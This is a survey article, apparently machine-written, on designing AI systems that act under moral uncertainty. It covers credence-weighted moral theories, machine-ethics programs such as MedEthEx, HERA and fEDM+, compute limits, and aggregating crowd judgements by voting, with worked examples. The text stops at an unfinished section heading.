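# AI decision-making that combines ethical reasoning, stakeholder judgements and moral probabilities

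## What is combined, and why

Several research programmes in artificial intelligence and philosophy aim to build machines that choose actions on moral grounds by combining explicit models of moral theories, judgements from people with a stake in the decision, and probabilities that express how much weight each theory should carry. This work draws on machine ethics, computational social choice (the algorithmic study of voting and other collective decisions), the philosophy of moral uncertainty, and research on planning, reinforcement learning and language models. Researchers illustrate the approach with cases such as a self-driving car choosing between two routes, or a small firefighting robot with time to attend to only one of two burning rooms.

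Each ingredient makes up for a weakness in a simpler design. The most obvious simple design programs one moral theory into the machine, which was long a common method in machine ethics. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) warn in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that a society whose members hold other views may not accept such a machine. Philosophers do not agree on a theory either. In a survey of philosophers cited by Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, 32 per cent supported consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), 31 per cent deontology (which judges them by rules and duties) and 37 per cent virtue ethics (which looks to character), so no theory had majority support.

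Asking people for their opinions avoids that choice, but Takeshita and colleagues object that a system built only on common opinion is conservative and cannot correct that opinion where it is wrong. Their main comparison is Delphi, a language model that learned from about 1.7 million items of everyday moral judgement. Its answers are hard to check where people disagree, whereas anyone who knows utilitarianism can check whether a utilitarian model's output fits the theory. A tally of opinions also omits people's reasons, while an explicit theory gives each verdict a reason that people can dispute.

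Another defect of a fixed rule is that it cannot account for doubt. In MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, Peter Eckersley, director of research at the Partnership on AI, argued that in many high-stakes situations it is inappropriate, perhaps dangerous, to program a single objective function (the one quantity a machine tries to maximize) as a description of someone's ethics. He said that people want several incompatible things and proposed building uncertainty into the algorithm.

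### The basic terms

A moral theory is a consistent way of judging actions, written as a rule, a ranking or a score. The score a theory gives an action is the action's choiceworthiness under that theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, and allows for theories that only rank options without numbers. Credence is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to a theory, and the credences of all the theories under consideration sum to 1. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) represents a theory as a function *t* from actions to real numbers, and uses a credence function *c* to give each theory its weight.

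A stakeholder is anyone whom the system's decisions affect or who must answer for them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) names designers, users and regulators as the people who need assurance that a machine behaves ethically. The wider definition used here also includes patients, pedestrians and others who never chose to use the machine. These groups can want different things, so a claim that a system reflects stakeholders' judgements means little unless we know whose judgements its builders collected.

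The probabilities in such a system represent moral uncertainty and outcome uncertainty, and a machine that acts in the world usually faces both at once. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate moral uncertainty with Alice, who has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. If she were instead sure of her duty to help but did not know whether the nets would arrive, she would face outcome uncertainty. Delivery records could settle that doubt, but not her doubt about the duty.

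### From judgements to action

Put in its most general form, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Gather judgements from stakeholders about cases like those the machine will meet.
2. Model the moral theories, so that each can score or rank the available actions.
3. Assign a credence to each theory.
4. Predict the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
5. Aggregate the theories' evaluations into one ranking.
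6. Carry out the highest-ranked action.
7. Revise the models, credences or predictions in the light of what happened and what people now think of it.

Individual projects tend to address only part of this. Szabo and Modgil describe a shorter pipeline: researchers elicit preferences in simulated scenarios, infer from them what each person values, and merge the results into one function for the machine to follow. Their own work concerns the merging. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, fix the credences in advance and leave it to later research to find out how a machine might revise them from experience.

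The simplest formula that joins the parts is

V(a) = Σₜ c(t) × Σₒ P(o | a) × t(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* a possible outcome, P(o | a) the probability of that outcome if the machine takes the action, and t(o) the score that theory *t* gives the outcome. The inner sum deals with outcome uncertainty by averaging one theory's scores over everything that might happen. The outer sum deals with moral uncertainty by averaging those results over the theories, weighted by the credence in each. The total, V(a), is the action's expected choiceworthiness, and the machine picks the action with the highest V(a).

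The inner sum is the standard expected-utility formula of decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains its appeal with the example of Jill, a physician whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and B and C have 0 each. Jill should therefore prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug. The outer sum extends this reasoning to theories, with credence replacing probability and choiceworthiness replacing utility. An action that no theory ranks first may likewise have the highest total.

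A small example shows how the whole formula works. A health service has one batch of vaccine, which it can send to either of two clinics. At the near clinic, the batch will certainly help 10 people. At the far one, it has a 50 per cent chance of helping 30 people and will otherwise help nobody. Under a theory that counts only total benefit, the near clinic scores 10 and the far one scores 0.5 × 30 = 15. Under a theory that forbids gambling with people's care, the near clinic scores 10 and the far one scores 0.

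| | Total-benefit theory | No-gambling theory | V at credences 0.6 and 0.4 | V at credences 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near clinic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Far clinic | 15 | 0 | 9 | 10.5 |

With a credence of 0.6 in the total-benefit theory and 0.4 in the no-gambling theory, the near clinic scores higher, 10 to 9. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the far clinic scores higher, 10.5 to 10. The far clinic scores higher whenever the credence in the total-benefit theory is above two thirds. The vaccine and the clinics are the same in both cases, so only the credences account for the different result.

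### Assumptions hidden in the sum

Adding scores from different theories makes sense only if they can be compared on a common scale. Multiplying both no-gambling scores by ten leaves that theory's ranking unchanged, but at credences of 0.7 and 0.3 the near clinic now wins by 37 to 10.5. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no common scale exists for utilitarianism and deontology.

The formula also requires fairly accurate probabilities. At credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the far clinic ranks higher only if its chance of success is above about 47.6 per cent. A planner who estimates that chance at "about half" cannot tell whether it is above that threshold.

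Credences can mean different things, and they are hard to measure. For Ecoffet and Lehman, a credence is a degree of belief in a theory, which a designer could set from personal conviction or from a survey of stakeholders. Szabo and Modgil mostly use it for the share of a group that supports the theory, but note that it can also express one person's confidence. A credence of 0.7 can therefore describe one official who is fairly sure that total benefit is what counts, or a district where seven in ten residents are entirely sure of it and the other three entirely reject it. In the district, the sum works as a weighted vote and does not imply that the majority is right. MacAskill and colleagues use exact numbers for convenience and do not assume that people have precise credences. In the vaccine case, a credence known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.7 does not settle the choice.

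The inner sum also assumes that every theory deals with risk by averaging. The no-gambling theory does not, because it objects to the gamble itself. It fits the formula only because an "outcome" may include the act that led to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, so "thirty people helped by a gamble" can score 0. This creates a problem if delivery to the near clinic is 99 per cent reliable instead of certain and the theory counts this too as gambling. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the near clinic's total then drops from 10 to 5.94, and the far clinic wins with 9. Real deliveries are never certain, so a designer would have to decide how much risk counts as a gamble, and the formula does not specify the threshold.

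Some philosophers doubt that moral and factual uncertainty belong in one calculation. MacAskill and colleagues mention an argument by Ittay Nissan-Rozen that nobody can plausibly account for both at once. They reject it, arguing that someone who is unsure how cautious morality requires us to be has no reason to accept the principle it rests on. For most of their book, though, they assume that the facts are known, to keep the theory simple.

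### Origins

Catholic theologians, among them Bartolomé de Medina in 1577 and Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, debated extensively how to act when moral authorities disagree. Modern philosophers took up the question late. MacAskill and colleagues counted one book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length before their own work.

Machine ethics, the study of how to build autonomous systems that uphold the values of the society around them, developed separately in the 2000s. Charisi and colleagues set out the distinction that organised much of the early work. In a top-down design, engineers choose a set of rules or a theory and base an algorithm on it. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns to tell right from wrong without being explicitly guided by any one theory. A hybrid design starts with rules or values and modifies them.

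Kyle Bogosian combined the two lines of work in 2017, when he proposed building machines that are themselves uncertain about morality. Takeshita and colleagues report that he gave two reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and where many theories compete, a machine that follows just one is unlikely to be following the right one. His method, taken from MacAskill's earlier work, merges the theories whose scores are comparable, converts rankings from theories that only rank options into points, rescales the results and adds them up, weighted by credence. He suggested, among other options, basing the credences on the share of philosophers who endorse each theory.

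Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue in which the proposal appeared, objected to it at once. In *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, they point out that it seems to assume one correct moral theory, with each candidate having some probability of being it. Many moral philosophers would dispute that picture, which resembles one account of the search for scientific truth. The editors add that the method suits consequentialists, who are open to trade-offs, better than people who hold some acts to be absolutely wrong. Bogosian had also considered the worry that people will disagree about the credences themselves, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. He conceded that errors would occur but saw no alternative. Boddington and colleagues offer the alternative of keeping a human being in the loop.

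They also suspect that a procedure for choosing between theories is a political device for settling rival claims rather than a way of finding the best moral answer. Szabo and Modgil avoid the first objection by reading credences as shares of a population, which does not require any theory to be true. That reading accepts that the procedure is political, so the builders then have to explain why a weighted sum is a fair way to settle the rival claims.

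### A specification for a complete system

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) sets out what a full framework would need. It separates "circumstantial dicta", the morally relevant facts of a situation, from "ethical prescripts", the moral objectives in order of priority. In its example, a self-driving car should first minimise casualties, then physical damage, then interference with its course. If the road is empty, the car takes the route that causes the least damage. If only one route has pedestrians, it takes the other. If three people are on its present path and two are on the alternative, the priorities favour turning, but the paper leaves open whether endangering the two is justifiable.

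Their central formula is again a double sum:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) × P(eⱼ | cᵢ) × u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

Here cᵢ is a circumstance, eⱼ a prescript and *u* the utility of the action given both. The middle term distinguishes this formula from the simpler one by making the weight of a moral objective depend on the situation, so that a high likelihood of pedestrians raises the priority of their safety. The utilities would come from empirical data or from priorities that stakeholders define, though Upreti and colleagues give no method for eliciting those priorities. To avoid starting afresh with each case, they propose storing the weights for each type of situation in a matrix, grouping similar matrices, and matching a new case to the nearest group.

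All this is a specification, and nobody has yet tested a system built to it. Some of the mathematics is still imprecise. The probabilities of the circumstances sum to 1, as they would if exactly one circumstance held at a time, but the medical examples are being in critical condition and having a history of heart disease, and both may well be true of the same patient. For circumstances that interact, Upreti and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which model how factors depend on one another, but the formula does not yet include these networks.

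The framework's five "desired theorems" are statements its designers would like to prove, each with a sketch of a possible proof: similar situations should produce similar moral priorities; decisions should maximise expected utility; small errors in the probabilities should have small effects; a learning system should settle into stable choices; and its decisions should correlate with human ones above a set threshold. The condition on small errors can hold for an action's score, but not in general for the choice itself, because a tiny change can reverse the choice between actions with nearly equal scores, as it does in the vaccine case. The condition on human agreement can conflict with one of the reasons for including moral theories, which is to correct common opinion where it is wrong. A machine that does this will score worse on that test than one that repeats the common opinion. Upreti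 and colleagues propose to start testing with simulations, such as driving scenarios, where they can compare the system's decisions with human judgements.

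## Writing moral theories as programs

Before a computer can apply a moral theory, someone has to turn it into a procedure with defined inputs and outputs. The output can be a verdict (permitted or forbidden), a ranking of the available actions, or a number for each action. The form of the output limits how a designer can combine the theory with others. Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires numbers, while some voting methods need only rankings.

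A dilemma from medical ethics shows the differences. A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Trying again may weaken the patient's control over her treatment, and accepting the refusal may harm her health.

### Duties learned from cases

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx in 2006 to give advice on dilemmas of this kind. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a weightier one. Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties, so the program learned a principle from cases that ethicists had judged. In 2014 Anderson and Anderson extended the method to other fields with a program called GenEth.

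In the learning process Charisi and colleagues describe, each training case compares two actions, one more ethical than the other. Every action has an integer for each morally relevant feature, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The integer gives the degree to which the feature is present if positive, or absent if negative. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples, to extract a principle for preferring one action to another.

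The output is a preference between two actions, and such preferences do not always form a ranking. Suppose that, under the learned principle, one action is preferable to another if it scores at least one point higher on protecting health and at most one point lower on respecting autonomy. The scores below are invented.

| | Protection of health | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 2 |
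| Try again later | 1 | 1 |
| Try again now | 2 | 0 |

The principle ranks trying later above accepting, and trying now above trying later, because each step gains one point of health and loses one point of autonomy. It does not rank trying now above accepting, because going directly from accepting to trying now loses two points of autonomy. Trying now is therefore the only action that no other action outranks. A designer who wants to use this theory in a voting method must first decide how to rank trying now against accepting.

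Other engineers skip the learning and rank the duties themselves. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Louise Dennis and others in which a software agent has a complete ordering of abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chooses the least unethical action by that ordering. This is simple to program, but a strict ordering ignores how serious each violation is. If avoiding harm ranks above respecting a refusal, even a slight harm to health counts for more than a serious intrusion.

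### Principles tested on a causal model

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and colleagues, evaluates an action by its consequences and how it causes them. The designer writes a small causal model, with variables for the robot's actions and their consequences and equations that link them. The model also contains a utility for each consequence and a list of the consequences the robot intends. Each moral principle is a logical test on this model that classifies the action as permissible or impermissible.

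A program can apply several moral tests to the same model. A utilitarian test permits only the action with the highest total utility. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, permits an action that causes harm if four conditions hold: the action is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good effect, and the good is large enough to justify the harm.

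Suppose that trying again leads the patient to take the medicine, with a utility of 5, but also distresses her, with a utility of −1. The total is 4, against 0 for accepting her refusal, so the utilitarian test favours trying again. Double effect also depends on why she changes her mind. If the robot persuades her by explaining the risks better, her distress is a side effect and the action can pass. If she gives in because she is distressed, the distress is the means and the action fails. The program can distinguish the two cases by setting "distress" to false and recalculating. She still takes the medicine in the model where the explanation persuades her, but not in the one where distress makes her give in. Both models have the same total utility, so a program that receives only the totals cannot tell them apart.

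HERA also includes the Pareto principle, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* is not strictly a moral theory. The principle rules out an action only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A verdict of permissible or impermissible also does not settle what to do when several actions pass, or when none does. A designer can write "permissible" as 1 and "impermissible" as 0, but the designer, not the theory, then sets the distance between them.

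### A principle as a limit on a planner

Many robots already choose their actions with a planner that maximises a reward. Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 2021 to keep such a planner and add a moral principle as a constraint. They call the result an ethically compliant autonomous system. The planner works on a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and the machine solves

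maximise R(π) subject to ρ(π) = true

where R(π) is the reward it can expect from following the policy and ρ is a moral principle that every policy either satisfies or violates. The reward covers the ordinary task, such as getting patients to take their medicine. Because the principle stands outside the reward, no gain on the task can make up for a violation.

The principle can forbid certain states, require the machine to act as a moral exemplar has acted in similar states, or set a penalty for neglecting each duty and limit the expected total. In the medicine case, suppose the rewards are 8 for trying now, 6 for trying later and 0 for accepting the refusal, and the penalties for disregarding the refusal are 3, 1 and 0. With a limit of 0, the robot must accept the refusal. A limit of 1 allows it to try later, and a limit of 3 allows it to try now. Whoever sets the limit therefore makes much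 of the moral judgement.

A constraint is hard to combine with other theories because it permits or forbids acts without scoring them. Programmers often give a violation a score of minus infinity. In a sum weighted by credence, that score rules out the act even if the theory has a credence of one in a million, since a millionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. A large finite penalty avoids this, but the prohibition is then no longer absolute, because high enough scores from other theories can outweigh the penalty.

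### Fuzzy rules that score risk

Rules with sharp boundaries are poorly suited to vague terms such as "seriously ill". In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so a patient can be "severely ill" to degree 0.6 and "moderately ill" to degree 0.4. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic to assess ethical risk and recommend an action. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) presents an earlier version of the framework, designed to accommodate any source of ethical guidance, from utilitarianism to religious belief or law. A related framework, *ff4ERA* (2025), computes a separate score for each type of ethical risk from a weight, a certainty factor and a risk level.

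Dyoub and Lisi apply fEDM+ to the patient who refuses medicine. The inputs are ratings from 0 to 10 for the severity of her condition and her mental state. The program converts each rating into degrees of membership in three overlapping categories (low, medium and high severity; bad, average and good mental state). It then uses three rules to assess the risk of physical harm and three more to choose an action based on that risk. The action is to accept the refusal if the risk is low, try later if it is medium and try now if it is high. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1. The program calculates a conclusion's degree of truth by multiplying this factor by the degree of truth of the rule's weakest condition.

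Human experts also tag each rule with one or more principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). To explain a decision, the program calculates how much each principle contributed:

Score(p, a) = Σᵣ μᵣ × CFᵣ

The sum covers the rules *r* that led to action *a* and have the tag *p*. Here μᵣ is the degree to which rule *r* applies, and CFᵣ is its certainty factor.

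For a patient who is severely ill but has a completely clear mind, "high severity" and "good mental state" are both true to degree 1. The relevant risk rule, tagged "beneficence", has a certainty factor of 0.7, so it makes "medium risk" true to degree 0.7. The matching action rule, tagged "beneficence" and "autonomy", also has a factor of 0.7, so "try again later" receives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Beneficence therefore scores 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19, autonomy 0.49 and nonmaleficence 0.

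A planner with the constraint "never repeat a request that a competent patient has refused" gives a different result for the same patient. It removes both ways of trying again and accepts the refusal, however much reward it loses. If her illness were only mild or moderate, fEDM+ would accept the refusal too. The two programs therefore give different results only when a competent patient is seriously ill, because only the fuzzy rules count severity against her refusal.

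In this case, the explanation links the decision to ask again after a refusal to autonomy because an expert attached that tag to the rule. The trace shows which labels went into a decision, but it cannot show whether the action respects the principles they name. Unlike a choiceworthiness score, the 0.49 combines the truth of the conditions with confidence in the rules, so multiplying it by a credence would not give a measure of how good the action is.

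### Checking the program against stakeholder profiles

Dyoub and Lisi previously compared their system's decisions with a single set of approved answers. fEDM+ instead uses several profiles, each with its own expected actions, order of principles, tolerance for risk and required level of agreement. The system counts as valid if, for every possible input, it agrees closely enough with at least one profile on both the action and the order of the principles. In their example, the system calculates a risk of 63.1 per cent and recommends trying again now.

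| Profile | Try later at a risk of | Try now at a risk of | Agreement on the action | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | 50–80% | above 80% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Clinician | 50% to below 60% | 60% or more | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hospital ethics board | 50–70% | above 70% | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The system misses all three thresholds, including the clinician's, although it chooses the action recommended in the clinician's profile. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty factor of the rule for trying now from 0.9 to 0.95, and that of the rule for trying later from 0.7 to 0.9. The reported scores match the products 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.7. If the scores are calculated that way, the changes would raise the clinician's score to 0.855, just above the threshold, but the other two only to 0.63. The system could then pass the test on actions, which requires only one profile to agree,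 while the patient advocate and the ethics board still rejected its choice. Adjusting the rules until they match the profiles also means that the profiles can no longer serve as an independent test.

A second check concerns a patient with a mild illness, a good mental state and minor long-term consequences. The advocate's profile requires "accept" to be true to a degree above 0.70, but the system reaches only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi report that raising one certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the result to 0.72. But their calculation omits the final rule's certainty factor, 0.88, which their own inference method includes. Including it gives about 0.63, so the system still fails the check.

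It is also unclear whose views the profiles represent. Dyoub and Lisi attribute them to a patient advocate, a doctor and the hospital authority, and say the reference values came from domain experts. They do not say how many people took part, how they recruited them or how they turned their opinions into numbers. They list no patients among the sources. The ranges of acceptable action are also closer together than the profiles' labels suggest, since under all three the robot may accept a refusal only when the risk is below 50 per cent. The profiles differ over how soon the robot should ask again, but none gives a competent patient the final say when the risk is high.

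### What a proof can establish

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a program meets a written specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish two main methods. Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests whether a system adheres to the specification, while logical proof derives the required behaviour from stated premises. Unlike a handful of test cases, either method can guarantee that the program meets its specification.

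For fEDM+, Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and examine the states it can reach. They find no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules in the first version of the patient model. Each of the three principles has at least one rule, and autonomy and nonmaleficence rules never recommend incompatible actions in the same state.

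These results hold only for the rules that were checked. A comparison with the stakeholder profiles showed that the model lacked nine expected rules and a factor that all three profiles included, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The revised model has a rule, tagged "nonmaleficence" and "beneficence", that the robot should try again now whenever those consequences are serious. It keeps the rule, tagged "autonomy", that the robot should accept when the present risk is low. Both rules apply to a patient who is at low risk today but faces serious long-term consequences, which is the type of conflict the earlier check was designed to exclude. Any change to the rules therefore requires a new verification.

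Even a complete proof that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is morally right. A model checker could confirm that one robot always respects a competent refusal and that another always ignores one. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that verification assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, and that developers still need to find out whether the system behaves as expected in varied cases.

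Errors can also arise before the verified part of the program runs. The agent in Dennis's system relies on external components to label each action with the principles it would violate. A proof that the agent selects the least unethical action holds only for the labels it receives, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong action even if the proof is sound. Charisi and colleagues describe the general difficulty engineers face in converting continuous sensor readings into discrete statements and reducing broad moral terms to one clear interpretation. In the medicine case, someone must decide which observations make a patient "competent".

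### How developers have tested their systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers that described 48 ethical machines in enough detail to classify. About half of the proposals used a single type of moral theory, mostly deontological or consequentialist, and about a quarter combined at least two. None relied on virtue ethics alone. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, while only about a tenth of the authors used learning alone.

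More than half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. MedEthEx and GenEth are among the minority whose developers tested them against expert judgement. The surveyors found no evaluation of HERA. Nearly 35 per cent of the machines explained their output, and fewer than 17 per cent let users give feedback.

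The field had no shared benchmark, and Tolmeijer and colleagues explain in their survey why one is hard to build. Public opinion varies between cultures and can be wrong, experts in ethics disagree, and the law does not address most everyday conduct. They recommend collecting typical cases from a single domain, with answers that experts in that domain accept. fEDM+ is more recent, but by their categories it would count as a partly verified system with a single case study, which falls short of the systematic testing they called for.

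### The cost of computing a theory

A clearly stated moral theory may still take too long to compute. Consequentialism is the usual example, because it requires an agent to compare all the possible consequences of every available action. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten billion sequences of ten. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, although the amount of calculation can grow much more slowly if each action affects only a few people nearby.

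Rules seem to require less computation. If a rule forbids five of the ten actions at every step, only 15,625 of the million six-step sequences remain. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) accept that rules can greatly reduce the search, but they point out that checking the rules takes more computation as the number of people and steps grows. With enough of both, there may be no permitted sequence left. The amount of computation saved also depends on what a rule is about. "Do not lie" concerns the act itself, whereas "do not put anyone in danger" requires many of the same predictions as consequentialism, and double effect requires a causal model as well.

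Kanwal and colleagues analyse this problem with two quantities. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that a machine represents separately plus the number of links between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it calculates. In their simplified model, a machine with computing budget *B* must satisfy

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α is the cost of representing each item, β is the cost of calculating its future, and *p* (at least 1) determines how quickly the cost rises with depth. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 120, a machine that represents 10 items can look 11 steps ahead. With 20 items it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

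Their worked example shows how a short time horizon can reverse a decision. A platform has two extremist users, two moderates and one "connector" who links the groups. It can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but create resentment, which spreads through the network. The table gives the welfare totals that Kanwal and colleagues calculated; totals closer to zero are better.

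| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because the backlash comes later than that. Over the unlimited horizon, this choice is worse by about 0.32, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth has the same effect, because a planner that treats the connector and the extremists as one group cannot sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks.

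Kanwal and colleagues treat moral theories as strategies for using a limited budget. In their model, an act utilitarian represents many people and adds up their welfare. A contractualist, who asks whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, considers few people but follows the consequences for them further, and judges the action by whoever fares worst. Kanwal and colleagues model virtue ethics as a trained habit that requires no calculation at the moment of action, and care ethics as close attention to a small network of relationships. They describe these mappings as deliberately schematic, and their example is a small simulation with parameters they chose themselves.

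On this account, two people can share the same values and still disagree because they use their limited reasoning differently. But the account measures every strategy by how closely it approaches a single consequentialist ideal, the discounted sum of welfare over time. A deontologist who refuses to break a promise for a small gain in welfare incurs regret by this measure, even though nothing has gone wrong on the deontologist's own view. Someone who rejects this ideal can still use the analysis of how much computation each strategy needs, for example by giving a theory less credence when the machine has too little time to compute the theory's scores properly.

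## Learning people's moral judgements and voting on them

A designer who has no agreed moral theory to program can start from people's judgements of particular cases. People compare pairs of outcomes, a statistical model learns which features of an outcome influence each person's choices, and a voting rule combines the models to decide a new dilemma. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars from the answers of 1.3 million website visitors.

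### From choices to weights

The system relies on a random-utility model. This describes each option by a list of features, gives every feature a weight, and adds random noise because people do not always choose the same way:

U(x) = β · x + ε

Here *x* lists the option's features, β lists one person's weights and ε is the noise. The term β · x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. On each occasion the person picks the option with the higher *U*. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues use, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the probability that the person picks *x* over *z* is

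P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *d*.

Suppose a car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups of pedestrians. One person's weights are 0.6 for each pedestrian spared and 0.9 if the group is crossing legally. Three pedestrians crossing against the lights score 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and one pedestrian crossing legally scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The difference is 0.3 and Φ(0.3) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that this person will spare the three 62 per cent of the time. With four pedestrians in the larger group, the difference rises to 0.9 and the probability to 82 per cent.

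To learn a person's weights, a program searches for the values that make that person's answers most probable. The search is fast because any local maximum of the function it maximises is also a global maximum.

The weights have no natural unit. They measure utility relative to the noise, so a person who answers consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, even if both care equally about the outcome. In work on kidney allocation, Noothigattu and colleagues similarly warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it does not follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable. Learned utilities therefore cannot serve directly as choiceworthiness scores, and a designer who wants to add them to a moral theory's scores still has to find a common scale.

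### The Moral Machine and its voters

The data came from the Moral Machine, a website for studying how people think self-driving cars should choose whom to harm. Each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses between two outcomes. An outcome has 22 features: whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor or a dog. Noothigattu and colleagues added the total number of characters as a 23rd feature. The data set held 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.

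In the learning stage, the system fitted a separate set of 23 weights to about 14 answers from each person. With more weights than answers, a program can usually find a set that reproduces every answer, whatever the person chose, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model describes how the person thinks.

The next stage averages the weights of the 1.3 million models to produce a single model, because a car in an emergency has a fraction of a second and cannot run them all. Ideally, the single model would reproduce the full distribution of rankings across voters, but no simple formula achieves this. Noothigattu and colleagues instead match the average utility of each option, and prove that averaging the weights does this best.

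Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose two voters have the weights in the example above, and a third gives 0.2 to each person spared and 1.5 to legal crossing.

| | Three people crossing illegally | One person crossing legally |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 (each) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Voter 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Summary model | 1.4 | 1.57 |

Two of the three voters lean towards sparing the larger group, but the summary model spares the single pedestrian because the third voter's preference is stronger relative to the noise. The model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a voter chooses. Someone who thinks strength should count may welcome the result, although a person can choose consistently without caring much.

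The last stage applies a voting rule to the summary model whenever a dilemma arises. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

### Why the choice of voting rule is hard

Different voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) gives an example equivalent to a vote with eleven voters and three options.

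| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Option A beats both B and C by six votes to five in head-to-head contests, so it wins under the Copeland rule, which counts such victories. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 14 points to A's 12 and C's 7.

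Head-to-head voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three voters rank three manoeuvres for a car:

- Voter 1: brake, swerve left, swerve right
- Voter 2: swerve left, swerve right, brake
- Voter 3: swerve right, brake, swerve left

The group prefers braking to swerving left, swerving left to swerving right, and swerving right to braking, each by two votes to one. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

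The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such trouble. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it shows that no rule can meet all these conditions at once:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group (the weak Pareto principle).
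- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

The theorem also holds when the voters are moral theories instead of people. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count never produces a cycle but fails the fourth condition. Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each half, x wins the Borda count by 6 points to y's 5. Without u and v, y wins by 3 points to 2, although every voter still ranks x and y in the same order. A car that used this rule might switch between two routes because a third, which it would never have taken, had become blocked.

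### Swap-dominance

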